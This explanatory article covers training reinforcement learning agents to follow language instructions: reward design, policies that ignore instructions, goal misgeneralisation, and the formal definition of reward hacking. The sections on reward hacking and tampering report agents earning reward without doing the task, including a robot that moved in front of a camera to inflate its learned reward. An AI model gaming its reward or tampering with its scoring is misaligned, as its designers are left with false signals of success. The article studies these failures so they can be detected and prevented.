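# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Earn Reward Without Following Instructions

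## Training an agent to follow instructions by reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, dialogue systems and machine control. They also use it to train agents to follow instructions given in language, such as "pick the chair" or "put the cup on the tray", in simulated rooms, in commercial video games and on physical robots.

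Training by reward is appealing because nobody has to show the agent how to cross a room or explain to it what a chair is. Someone writes a program meant to give reward when the agent has followed the instruction, and the agent learns from that reward. But any behaviour that triggers the reward will earn it, and following the instruction is not always the only such behaviour, or the easiest one to learn.

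### A room with two objects

In an example task, an agent stands at one end of a small room, with a chair and a refrigerator at the other end, and receives the instruction "pick the chair". The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where the objects and the agent are and which way the agent faces. An *action* is one item from a short fixed list, such as move forward, look left or step sideways. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number and nearly always zero. An *episode* runs from the starting position until the agent touches one of the objects or time runs out. The next episode takes place in a new room, with other objects and another instruction.

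The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses. Written π(a | s), it gives the probability of action a in state s. In current systems a neural network computes those probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. (In a three-dimensional world the agent receives only the picture from where it stands, not the state itself. Writing s for both is a common simplification.)

The policy should maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, give the standard form:

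r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If touching the chair gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, a common choice, an agent that reaches the chair on its 20th action gets a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The return falls to about 0.55 if the agent takes 60 actions and about 0.05 if it takes 300, even though the reward for touching the chair is always 1.

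Training aims to raise the *expected* return, which is the average over all the rooms and instructions the environment may produce and over the randomness in the agent's own choices. A policy can do well on that average while failing completely on some instructions.

### A reward that depends on the words

In a *grounded language environment*, simulated or physical, the agent receives text along with what it sees, and the words refer to things it can see and do there. Luketina and colleagues distinguish tasks in which language states the goal from tasks in which text only helps, as a manual helps with a video game. An agent can in principle master the game without the manual, but when the task is to pick one of two objects, the designer intends the agent to need the instruction to tell which one.

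To express this, the reward function needs a further input. An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action, R(s, a). An *instruction-conditioned reward* is R(s, a, c), where c is the instruction, a letter that Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, also use. The policy receives the same extra input and becomes π(a | s, c). For the room with the chair and the refrigerator, the reward might look like this:

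| The agent touches | c = "pick the chair" | c = "pick the refrigerator" |
|---|---|---|
| the chair | +1 | −1 |
| the refrigerator | −1 | +1 |

Along each row the state and the action stay the same. Only the words change, and the reward flips its sign.

Computing R requires a program that can check every possible instruction against every possible state. Bahdanau and colleagues illustrate how much work this takes with the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The program must accept an L in any position and orientation, even with irrelevant blue blocks around it, and reject everything else. Simpler instructions can also be ambiguous. One of their tasks, set in a small grid world, has 990 possible instructions about where to put things relative to other things. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "north" of a block means only the square immediately above it,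 so a block in the top right corner is not north of one in the bottom left. Generating instructions from templates keeps this work manageable, and Luketina and colleagues found such synthetic language in most of the work they surveyed.

All of that understanding is built into the environment. The agent receives the words as symbols with no meaning attached, and occasionally receives a number as its reward. It has to learn from these rewards alone that they are related to the text.

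Most experiments in this line of research use actor-critic learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of the return it can expect. The algorithm makes the agent's actions more probable when an episode turns out better than the estimate, and less probable when it turns out worse. Suppose that early in training the agent happens to bump into the chair while the text reads "pick the chair". It earns +1, and walking to the chair becomes more probable. Later, in a similar room, it bumps into the chair while the text reads "pick the refrigerator". It earns −1, and walking to the chair becomes less probable. If the network ignores the words, the two corrections roughly cancel. To fit both episodes, the network has to make its choice depend on the word. The agent can therefore learn about language from reward only through the difference between episodes that look alike but have different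 text. Because the rooms hardly ever repeat, this takes a great many episodes.

### The DeepMind experiment of 2017

Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the founding experiment in this line of research, which they reported in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017). They added a text channel to DeepMind Lab, a simulator that the agent sees in first person. Each episode placed the agent in a single room, equally far from two objects, and gave it a word that described only one of them. The 59 words included shapes, colours, surface patterns such as "striped", and comparisons such as "larger" and "darker". The agent received a reward of +1 for selecting the right object and −1 for selecting the wrong one. A new episode began immediately after a selection, or after 300 steps without one.

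The agent was a single neural network. One part processed images, another processed the instruction, and a third combined the two and passed the result to a memory, whose output was used to choose actions. The agent began with minimal prior knowledge, so it had to learn to see, walk and read at the same time. According to Hermann and colleagues, before words can make any difference, the agent must tell objects from floors and walls, sense how objects differ, and manage to look and move in the same direction. It must also infer, without being programmed or taught to, that success always depends on both the picture and the text.

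With reinforcement learning alone, the agent's learning curve showed no progress after millions of episodes. The team had trained 16 copies of each version of the agent with different settings and plotted the best five, so an unlucky choice of settings probably doesn't explain the failure. The team thought the agent failed because it could learn only from the comparatively rare moments when it selected an object, and made no use of the images it received on the way there.

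The agent learned because of a set of auxiliary tasks, which are prediction problems that the network solves alongside the main task. In temporal autoencoding, the network predicts the next image from the current image and the chosen action. In language prediction, it predicts the instruction word from the image, which is possible because the room always contains something that the word describes. In reward prediction, it predicts a reward from a replay of the moments before it, and value replay gives it extra practice at estimating the return. The agent that combined all four learned fastest. These tasks change how the network represents images and instructions, but they don't change the rewards for touching objects.

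Reward alone can sometimes teach an agent words. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, trained a similar agent on 56 words without any auxiliary task. The agent learned them, slowly at first and then with a sudden acceleration. The size of the reward (+10 and −10, with 0 if time ran out), the time limit (100 steps) and part of the vocabulary differed from the earlier study, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Adding reward prediction sped up the learning. Bahdanau and colleagues saw a similar effect in their grid world, where reward prediction raised an ordinary actor-critic agent's success rate to 99.9%. Auxiliary tasks seem to help a great deal, but whether they are necessary seems to depend on the environment.

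There is also decent evidence that the 2017 agent had learned what the words meant rather than just memorising which objects earned reward. Hermann and colleagues trained it on about 90% of the possible colour-shape pairs, such as "blue ladder", and tested it on the rest. Both objects in each test room came from pairs it had never been given as instructions, so it could not find the right one by ruling out a familiar one. An agent that ignored the words would have been right half the time, and this one did far better. An agent that already knew some words also learned new ones faster than an agent starting from scratch, partly because it could already see and move around.

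### From blank networks to pretrained ones

Few developers now start from an untrained network. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) took an intermediate step in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* by giving a reinforcement learning agent the language encoder of BERT, a model pretrained on text. In about 90% of episodes, the agent found and lifted whichever of two objects the instruction named. The current design is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into movements.

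Developers typically train a VLA first by imitation, without reward. They adjust the model until it gives high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations, each paired with its instruction (*RL²-VLA*, 2026). But *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained policies still fall short of the reliability that real use demands, so some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent for video games that learns first from human play, then from reward on tasks that each consist of a starting situation, a text instruction and a function that verifies success. The robotics company Physical Intelligence also added reinforcement learning after imitation, for a robot that folds laundry and makes espresso. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled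 its output per hour on some of the hardest tasks.

A pretrained model that already connects the word "chair" with chairs has much less to learn than the agent of 2017 had. But reinforcement learning still reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and models that have learned different things can earn the same score.

In their 2017 word-learning study, Hill and colleagues taught an agent some words that always went with one colour and one shape. "Dax" always meant a black pencil, and the agent met neither black things nor pencils in any other context. They then offered it a blue pencil and a black fork and asked for the dax. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose the black fork, while one that had learned twenty shape words and no colour words tended to choose the blue pencil. Taking "dax" to mean either "black" or "pencil" would have earned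 the full reward in training, because the two had always appeared together.

Those agents did use the word, but Hermann and colleagues also allowed for policies that do well without understanding the text. To keep agents from learning "degenerate strategies", they balanced the rewards "where possible" so that an agent acting at random would earn zero on average. Many other environments set rewards differently. If one gives +1 for picking the chair under the instruction "pick the chair", other policies might earn the same reward.

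## What makes a policy degenerate

A policy is *degenerate* if it earns much or all of the available reward without doing what the instruction says. Whether a policy is degenerate depends on the reward as well as the behaviour. For example, if the chair is the right object half the time, an agent that always walks to it, whatever the instruction, averages zero when right objects give +1 and wrong ones give −1. If wrong objects give 0 instead, the same agent earns half the maximum.

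### Ignoring the instruction

A policy is *instruction-blind* if, for every state s, action a and instruction c,

π(a | s, c) = π(a | s)

Here the state s is everything the agent has observed so far, apart from the instruction. Changing the instruction doesn't change a blind policy's action probabilities, so an onlooker who already knows the state learns nothing about the instruction from the actions. The *conditional mutual information* I(A; C | S), which is zero for a blind policy, measures in bits how much the action reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about the instruction once the state is known.

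Blindness to instructions matters only in states where different instructions call for different actions. Even a policy that follows instructions perfectly will act the same way under different instructions much of the time, for example while crossing an empty floor towards two objects that stand side by side. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimated the measure at each moment of a robot's movements. Low values clustered in the middle of a task, while the arm was reaching or carrying, and high values tended to occur near decision points.

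A measured value of zero doesn't prove that a policy is blind, though. *LangForce* (2026) gives an upper bound:

I(A; C | S) = H(C | S) − H(C | A, S) ≤ H(C | S)

H(C | S) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If one kitchen always comes with "close the drawer", that uncertainty is zero. The mutual information is then zero for every policy, including one that would carry out any other instruction perfectly. *LangForce* uses the bound to explain why robot policies learn to ignore language, and *CAST* (2025) similarly predicts that a model will attend to language when the language adds information about the action that the observation lacks. Both arguments concern what the training data can teach. Testing whether a trained policy ignores instructions requires giving it one that does not normally come with the scene.

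### Sensitivity and compliance

A policy is *sensitive* if its behaviour changes with the instruction, and it *complies* if the behaviour is what the instruction asked for. The room with the chair and the refrigerator shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that both instructions are equally likely, and treat the choice of object as a single action:

| Policy | I(A; C \| S) | Picks the named object |
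|---|---|---|
| always picks the named object | 1 bit | 100% |
| always picks the other object | 1 bit | 0% |
| picks the named object three times in four | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| picks the named object one time in four | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| always picks the chair | 0 bits | 50% |

Blindness to instructions is neither necessary nor sufficient for failing to follow them. An agent that always does the opposite of what it is told is as sensitive to instructions as a perfect follower. The agent that always picks the chair is blind, yet it complies half the time, and it would comply every time if nobody ever asked for anything else. Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when using mutual information to look for robots that respond to language. Sometimes different instructions produced different but equally wrong movements, and sometimes an instruction made the robot consistently choose the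 wrong movement.

Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, measured both properties in HAMT, an agent that follows route descriptions through scanned buildings. They led it along part of a recorded route, then compared its probabilities for the next move with and without one added sentence. An instruction to turn left and walk on raised the probability of moving left by 0.38. "Walk towards the" followed by the name of a visible object raised the probability of heading for that object by 0.069, a small but statistically clear effect. On average, HAMT gave only 12% of its probability to moves toward the object, although at least one was always available. The added sentence also cut its probability of stopping from 65% to 37%, so the agent reacted to the instruction largely by continuing to walk, without heading for the object.

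A network can also represent the instruction internally without acting on it. According to *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a linear classifier can read the requested target from the internal activity of robot policies whose actions don't follow the instruction. This is a good reason to define blindness by actions alone. The paper also reports that, in the two policies it analyses, the words contribute less to the choice of action than the camera images or the robot's own position do. But this finding is based on a measure of attention inside the network, and a small share of attention may still be enough, since choosing between two cups takes only one bit of information.

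### The best policy, or one where learning got stuck

A degenerate policy may be the best one under the reward as written, or a poor one that the agent never improved on. People often confuse these two cases, which need different remedies.

In an invented example, an agent is given a red cup and a blue cup and told to "put the red cup on the tray", but the reward program only checks that some cup is on the tray. Delivering the nearer cup takes 20 actions and the farther one 40, and the red cup is nearer half the time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always takes the nearer cup gets a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. An agent that follows the instruction gets 0.83 when the red cup is near and 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, when it is far, which averages 0.75. Ignoring the colour earns the higher return, so longer training or better exploration will only make the agent ignore it more reliably. To get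 an agent that follows the instruction, the developer has to change the reward or the task.

If the program also checks the colour, and the first delivery ends the episode with no reward for the wrong cup, taking the nearer cup yields about 0.41 on average, while following the instruction still yields 0.75. An agent that keeps taking the nearer cup then earns roughly half of what it could. It may have got stuck because taking any cup brings some reward early in training, while the words are of no use until the network can tell the cups apart. The reward doesn't need fixing here, but better exploration or auxiliary tasks like those of the 2017 DeepMind agent might help.

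We can tell the cases apart by comparing the degenerate policy's return with that of a policy that follows the instructions, both under the reward as written. Behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that some well-known examples of agents exploiting a faulty reward are not optimal under that reward, and that better optimisation often changes behaviour in unexpected ways.

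### Incompetence, wrong goals and tampering

An incompetent agent fails because it can't do the task, such as when it can't find the door or grip the cup. It usually earns little reward and so isn't degenerate, but average reward doesn't always distinguish incompetent agents from degenerate ones. With rewards of +1 and −1, an agent that never touches anything and an agent that picks objects at random both average zero. Counting how often each one touches an object tells them apart.

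In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a goal that agrees with it only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, suggest that training favoured this policy because always moving right is so simple in terms of actions. *CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation as behaving like a maximiser of the true reward R only in training, but like a maximiser of some other reward R′ both in training and outside it.

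*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training a bot that knew the order went ahead of it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly.

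A blind policy can also be a case of goal misgeneralisation. If every training scene allows only one sensible task, a blind robot does what each instruction says, and all its reward is correct. It fails only when somebody asks for a different task in a familiar scene. The agent that takes the nearer cup, in contrast, disobeys instructions during training and earns reward for it.

*Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. An agent that guesses isn't tampering, because the reward program still runs as written. Skalse and colleagues consider this boundary somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state recorded its effects. In one borderline example they cite, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved in front of the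 camera in a way that made the learned reward wrongly high.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues start from two reward functions. One is the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the other is the *proxy*, which the agent trains on. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under the two. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

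J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

This means the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen clean.

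The definition covers faulty rewards but leaves out failed learning and goal misgeneralisation, which seems right. Suppose the designer wants an agent to pick up a chair and nothing else, but the agent can pick up objects one after another until the reward arrives, with no penalty for wrong picks. With two objects and no discounting, an agent that tries both in random order always gets the proxy reward, but it does what the designer wanted only half the time. An agent that reads the instruction and picks up only the chair, but fails in one episode out of ten, scores 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. The two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. When learning gets stuck under a correct reward, the proxy and the true reward are the same function, so they can't rank agents differently. The same holds for goal misgeneralisation in the blind robot's one-task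 scenes, as long as the two rewards agree on everything possible there.

Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, not of a policy, and almost every pair is hackable. This is easiest to show for an agent that may toss a coin at the start of an episode to decide how to behave. Suppose a pair is not hackable, and that neither reward gives all policies the same score. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score under each reward takes every value from the lowest to the highest. Any other policy therefore matches the mixture's score at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α were smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them would score higher than that policy under the first reward and lower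 under the second, so the pair would be hackable. The same argument rules out α being larger than β. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary policies without the initial coin toss.

Any proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward is hackable, unless something restricts which policies the agent can adopt. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

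*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that can classify a particular policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and a policy counts as reward hacking if optimising that proxy leaves it with less true reward than the reference policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward and π* is the best policy under the proxy. For instruction following, the classification depends heavily on the reference policy. The agent that tries both objects would count as reward hacking if the reference were a robot that already complies 90% of the time, but not if it were an untrained robot that rarely picks up anything.

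### What "reward-maximising" means

Calling a policy reward-maximising can mean that no other policy scores higher, or that the agent is aiming at reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will generally not have reward as their main aim. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his account, the learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen some of the network's computations, not to tell the agent what is good. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise the rubbish and carry it there, and these need not involve a representation of reward.

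Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, and gives no advantage to an agent that cares about reward itself. He also doesn't accept the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy as evidence against his view, because their conditions fail for agents that can't try everything. In a September 2023 note, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world. One commenter agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but pointed out that deep reinforcement learning does typically search for policies that get a lot of reward.

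The agent that visited the coloured spheres fits Turner's account. Its observations included its past rewards, yet it kept following the wrong bot despite repeated penalties. This is weak evidence, since an agent whose goal was reward but that had never learned to use that input might have done the same.

The objection doesn't affect the calculation for the two cups, because taking the nearer cup maximises the reward as written whether or not anything in the network represents reward. But it does mean that an agent won't necessarily seek out a degenerate policy just because that policy would earn the most reward. The agent has to try the behaviour, or something close to it, before reward can strengthen it.

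### Testing a trained policy

The simplest test is to remove the instruction. A researcher can train a second policy that never receives instructions, to see how much reward can be earned without them, or give the original policy an empty instruction at test time, to see whether it relied on the text. The results of the second method are harder to interpret, since a policy may also do badly simply because its training never included an empty instruction.

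Either score needs to be compared with the chance rate. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports the first version on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated robot tasks that share one scene. A policy that ignores the instruction should choose the right task one time in ten. The policy trained without language scored 8.6% on identifying the task and 9.2% on completing it, both close to chance. A 90% success rate on this set is therefore good evidence that a policy uses its instructions, but it would not be evidence of this in a scene that allows only one task.

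Chance performance can depend on how an agent moves, not just on the number of options. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see a coin would run into it because it lay on the agent's path. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some influence even on an agent that generally seemed to ignore it. Yang and colleagues compared HAMT with a hypothetical agent that merely prefers to walk straight ahead, and found that the two had similar distributions of directions relative to the named object.

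Changing the instruction while the scene stays the same directly tests whether a policy meets the definition of blindness. Chen and colleagues let a robot begin one LIBERO-Goal task, switched the instruction at various moments to each of the other tasks, and counted how often it completed the new one. Three openly available vision-language-action models each succeeded more than 90% of the time when the instruction stayed the same, but 25%, 30% and 40% of the time after a switch. Those figures probably understate how well the models use language, because a robot that already holds a bottle may have to put it down first, and no training demonstration included a change of instruction.

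Changing the scene while keeping the instruction the same can expose a failure that the other tests miss. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and π0.5, two models from Physical Intelligence, on instructions such as picking the object to the left of another. In familiar layouts, π0.5 chose correctly 99.1% of the time, but only 16.0% when the instruction was left empty, so it clearly used the text. When the objects exchanged places, π0.5's score fell to 45.5% and π0's fell from 98.2% to zero. Random choices would sometimes have been correct, so π0 was apparently making the same mistake every time. Guo and colleagues think that it relied on learned associations between scenes and tasks, and used the instruction as little more than a label. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports a related failure in a policy that seemed to distinguish opposite instructions. When the researchers substituted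 an image associated with the opposite movement, the robot's motion shifted towards that movement.

In all these tests, clumsiness can look like disobedience, because a robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it fails just like one that reaches for the wrong cup. Guo and colleagues therefore score each stage of a task twice. The Intent Score records whether the robot went for the right object, place or movement, and the Execution Score records whether it completed that step. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model scored 70.9% for intent and 51.2% for execution on familiar tasks involving colour, size and shape, so part of its trouble was in carrying out the steps rather than in understanding the instruction. The scoring also detects when a robot reaches the right final state through the wrong steps. A fifth of the score depends on what happens after the task is done. To get full marks, the robot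 has to stop and leave everything else alone.

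## Guessing and doing nothing

In many instruction-following tasks, the episode ends as soon as the agent selects an object, right or wrong. An agent that can't yet use the instruction can *guess*, by selecting an object without regard to the instruction, or *abstain*, by selecting nothing until time runs out. Which of the two earns more reward depends on the *wrong-choice penalty*, the negative reward for selecting the wrong object.

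### What a guess is worth

Suppose that a room contains N objects and the instruction describes exactly one of them. Selecting that object gives +1, selecting any other gives −p, and running out of time gives 0. An agent that selects at random is right with probability 1/N and wrong with probability (N − 1)/N. Leaving discounting aside for now, its average reward is

V(guess) = 1/N − p(N − 1)/N

The same formula holds for an agent that always walks to the nearest object, as long as the named object is equally likely to be in any position. The average is zero when

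p = 1/(N − 1)

Guessing earns more than abstaining when the penalty is below this break-even value, and less when it is above. The break-even penalty is 1 with two objects, 0.5 with three, 0.25 with five and about 0.11 with ten. It falls because a guess is more likely to be wrong when there are more objects, so a smaller penalty is enough to offset the reward from occasional correct guesses.

An agent that follows the instruction with accuracy q, and always selects something, averages

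V(q) = q − p(1 − q) = (1 + p)q − p

An agent that guesses has q = 1/N. V(q) rises with q whatever the penalty, so an agent that follows the instruction better than chance earns more than one that guesses, provided both take equally long. The penalty widens the gap between them from q − 1/N to (1 + p)(q − 1/N) but can't change their order. It does affect whether each of them earns more than an agent that selects nothing, since selecting earns more than abstaining only when q is above p/(1 + p), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 17% for a penalty of 0.2.

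For example, a room might contain one correct object and three wrong ones, with a reward of +1 for picking the correct object and −1 for picking a wrong one. A random pick averages 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5, while touching nothing earns 0, so an agent that can't read the instruction does best to touch nothing. Learning a little doesn't help at first. If the instruction is "pick the red chair", two of the four objects are red, and the agent has learned colours but not shapes, it can narrow the choice to two objects, but guessing between them still averages 0.

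### Penalties in published tasks

In both the 2017 DeepMind experiment and the word-learning study by Hill and colleagues, guessing earns exactly the same reward on average as doing nothing. In several later tasks, guessing earns more.

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built a widely used environment for *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The agent receives an instruction such as "Go to the green torch" in a room with five objects, and the episode ends when it reaches any of them or after 30 steps. Chaplot and colleagues describe the rewards only as positive for the right object and negative for any other. The size of the penalty determines whether guessing earns reward on average. If the right object earns 1, a guess breaks even at a penalty of 0.25, averaging +0.04 if the penalty is 0.2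 and −0.04 if it is 0.3. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) reused the environment in *ACTRCE* with a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 otherwise, so a guess averages 0.2.

*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) describes another task in Doom, with two objects. The agent knows which one is the target, though not necessarily from words. The right object gives +10, the wrong one −1, and reaching the limit of 50 steps −0.1. A penalty this small hardly affects a guesser, which still averages 4.5. ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the documentation of the platform's ready-made tasks, includes one in which a message on the screen names one of three monsters to kill. Killing the right monster gives +106 and killing a wrong one −44, which puts a guess just above break-even. (The task also charges for every shot and every moment that passes, which makes doing nothing expensive.)

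Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, did not penalize wrong choices. Their agent has to learn an object's name from a single encounter. In the first phase of an episode, it looks at three everyday objects in a simulated room and receives a nonsense name for each, such as "This is a dax". The objects then change places, and the agent receives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The names change every episode, so the agent can't reuse those it learned earlier. Lifting the right object earns a reward of 1, and lifting a wrong one ends the episode with no further reward. The agent also gets 0.1 for each object it visits in the first phase. An agent that visits all three and then guesses averages 0.63 out of a possible 1.3 without remembering any names.

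| Task | Objects | Right | Wrong | Average for a guess | Penalty at which a guess averages zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind experiment of 2017 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hill and colleagues, word learning | 2 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| *From Sparse to Dense* | 2 | +10 | −1 | +4.5 | 10 |
| ViZDoom, named monster | 3 | +106 | −44 | +6 | 53 |
| Hill and colleagues, nonsense names | 3 | +1 | 0 | +0.33 | 0.5 |
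| Chan and colleagues, five objects | 5 | +1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.25 |

The averages leave out discounting, the rewards for visiting objects, and any penalties for shots or time. In every row, an agent that reliably selected the right object would earn far more than one that guessed. Guessing is not the best policy per episode under any of these schemes, unless following the instruction takes much longer. It is a stage in learning that an agent may or may not get past.

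### Learning to touch nothing

A high penalty can also get in the way of learning, so the table doesn't mean that every task should have a penalty at or above the break-even point.

In the four-object room, an agent that learns by an actor-critic method sometimes bumps into an object by chance early in training. It loses half a point on average when it does, so it becomes less likely to approach objects. If this continues until the agent hardly ever reaches an object, nearly every episode ends with a reward of 0. This matches the agent's running estimate, so those episodes give it no error to learn from. The agent could earn close to +1 per episode by reading the instruction, but to learn to read, it would need many episodes in which it selects objects, and at first it would lose points in most of them.

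An agent that guesses still collects evidence, because each selection shows whether an object earned a reward under a given instruction. A penalty large enough to stop guessing can therefore also deprive the agent of the experience it needs to learn to follow instructions. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. A direct test would vary only the penalty and count how often the agent touches any object.

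A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that favours spreading probability over several actions. Chaplot and colleagues used one to improve exploration, as did Hill and colleagues in the nonsense-name task. The bonus makes an agent less likely to settle into never approaching anything, though a small bonus may not outweigh a large penalty.

Another approach is to shorten the period in which the agent can't read. In a word-learning study, Hill and colleagues first trained an agent on just two shape words. When its average reward over 1,000 consecutive trials reached 9.8 out of 10, or about 99% correct choices, they raised the number of words to five, then ten, then 40. This agent learned all 40 sooner than one trained on all of them from the start. An agent that already knew 20 words also learned new ones faster than an agent that knew only two, although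 both had already learned to see and move, so some of the slow start was due to language itself. Starting with a few words would probably let a designer set a higher penalty, because the agent would spend less time losing points.

### Agents that stay at chance

The nonsense-name task gives the clearest evidence of agents getting stuck at guessing. Hill and colleagues compared four designs of the agent's memory, each trained for a billion steps. With reinforcement learning alone, the four designs selected the right object in 32% to 34% of episodes, compared with 33% for random selection. They then added a reconstruction task, in which the network must reproduce the image and words it has just received. Two designs then reached 98%, and the other two averaged 61% and 64%.

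The rewards were the same with and without the reconstruction task, so one third was not the most an agent could earn. When each object kept its ordinary name from episode to episode, even the simplest of the four designs learned to follow the instructions, so the basic idea was not too hard for these networks. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference in the nonsense-name task to prediction and memory. The two successful designs can use a word to look up the image that came with it. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward for guessing also hindered the other agents, because every version gave the same reward for a lucky guess.

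They repeated the test in DeepMind Lab, with a choice between two objects, and used the reconstruction task throughout. Two of the designs again ended at chance, scoring 50% and 48%. The other two averaged 70% and 80% over five runs each, with only two or three of the five mastering the task. Those averages are about what we would expect if the successful runs scored 100% and the rest stayed at 50%. If so, copies of the same agent, trained on the same rewards from different random starting points, either learned to use the names or kept guessing. This fits the view that agents get stuck guessing during training much better than the view that guessing is the best available policy.

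An agent in this task can also fail by not looking at the objects, because it then never receives their names and can only guess. According to Hill and colleagues, the final reward was too remote for the agent to learn to look without the 0.1 reward for each visit. One of the memory designs succeeded without the visit rewards once the researchers gave it a bonus for observations unlike those already in its memory.

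Chaplot and colleagues also had an agent that scored near chance. They compared two ways of combining the instruction with the image. The simpler one, concatenation, places the two sets of numbers side by side. In *gated attention*, the instruction determines how strongly each visual feature counts, so a word such as "green" can strengthen the features that respond to green things. When all five objects stood in a row in front of the agent, both methods selected the right one every time. In the hard version of the task, the agent and the objects started in random places, often out of sight of each other. Gated attention scored 83% on this version, while concatenation scored 24% and, in the researchers' words, "fails to show any considerable performance". On combinations of words that had not occurred in training, gated attention scored 73% and concatenation 12%.

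A random pick among five objects is right 20% of the time, and a score of 24% over 100 test episodes is too close to distinguish from chance. This agent may have picked at random, but it had only 30 steps to find an object, so it could also have scored about 24% by reaching one in half of the episodes and choosing correctly in half of those. To tell which happened, we would need to know how many episodes ended without a selection.

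Scores below chance are informative too. Chan and colleagues ran the published code for the gated-attention agent on the same hard task. It succeeded 10% of the time after 8 million frames and 9% after 16 million, about half of what an agent would get by always picking an object at random. An agent that ignored the instruction could score that low only if it often reached no object at all. The gated-attention agent probably still had trouble finding its way around, so its low score is little evidence of whether it was reading the instruction. It scored 73% after 150 million frames, so stopping the run at 16 million would have led to the wrong conclusion that it couldn't learn the task.

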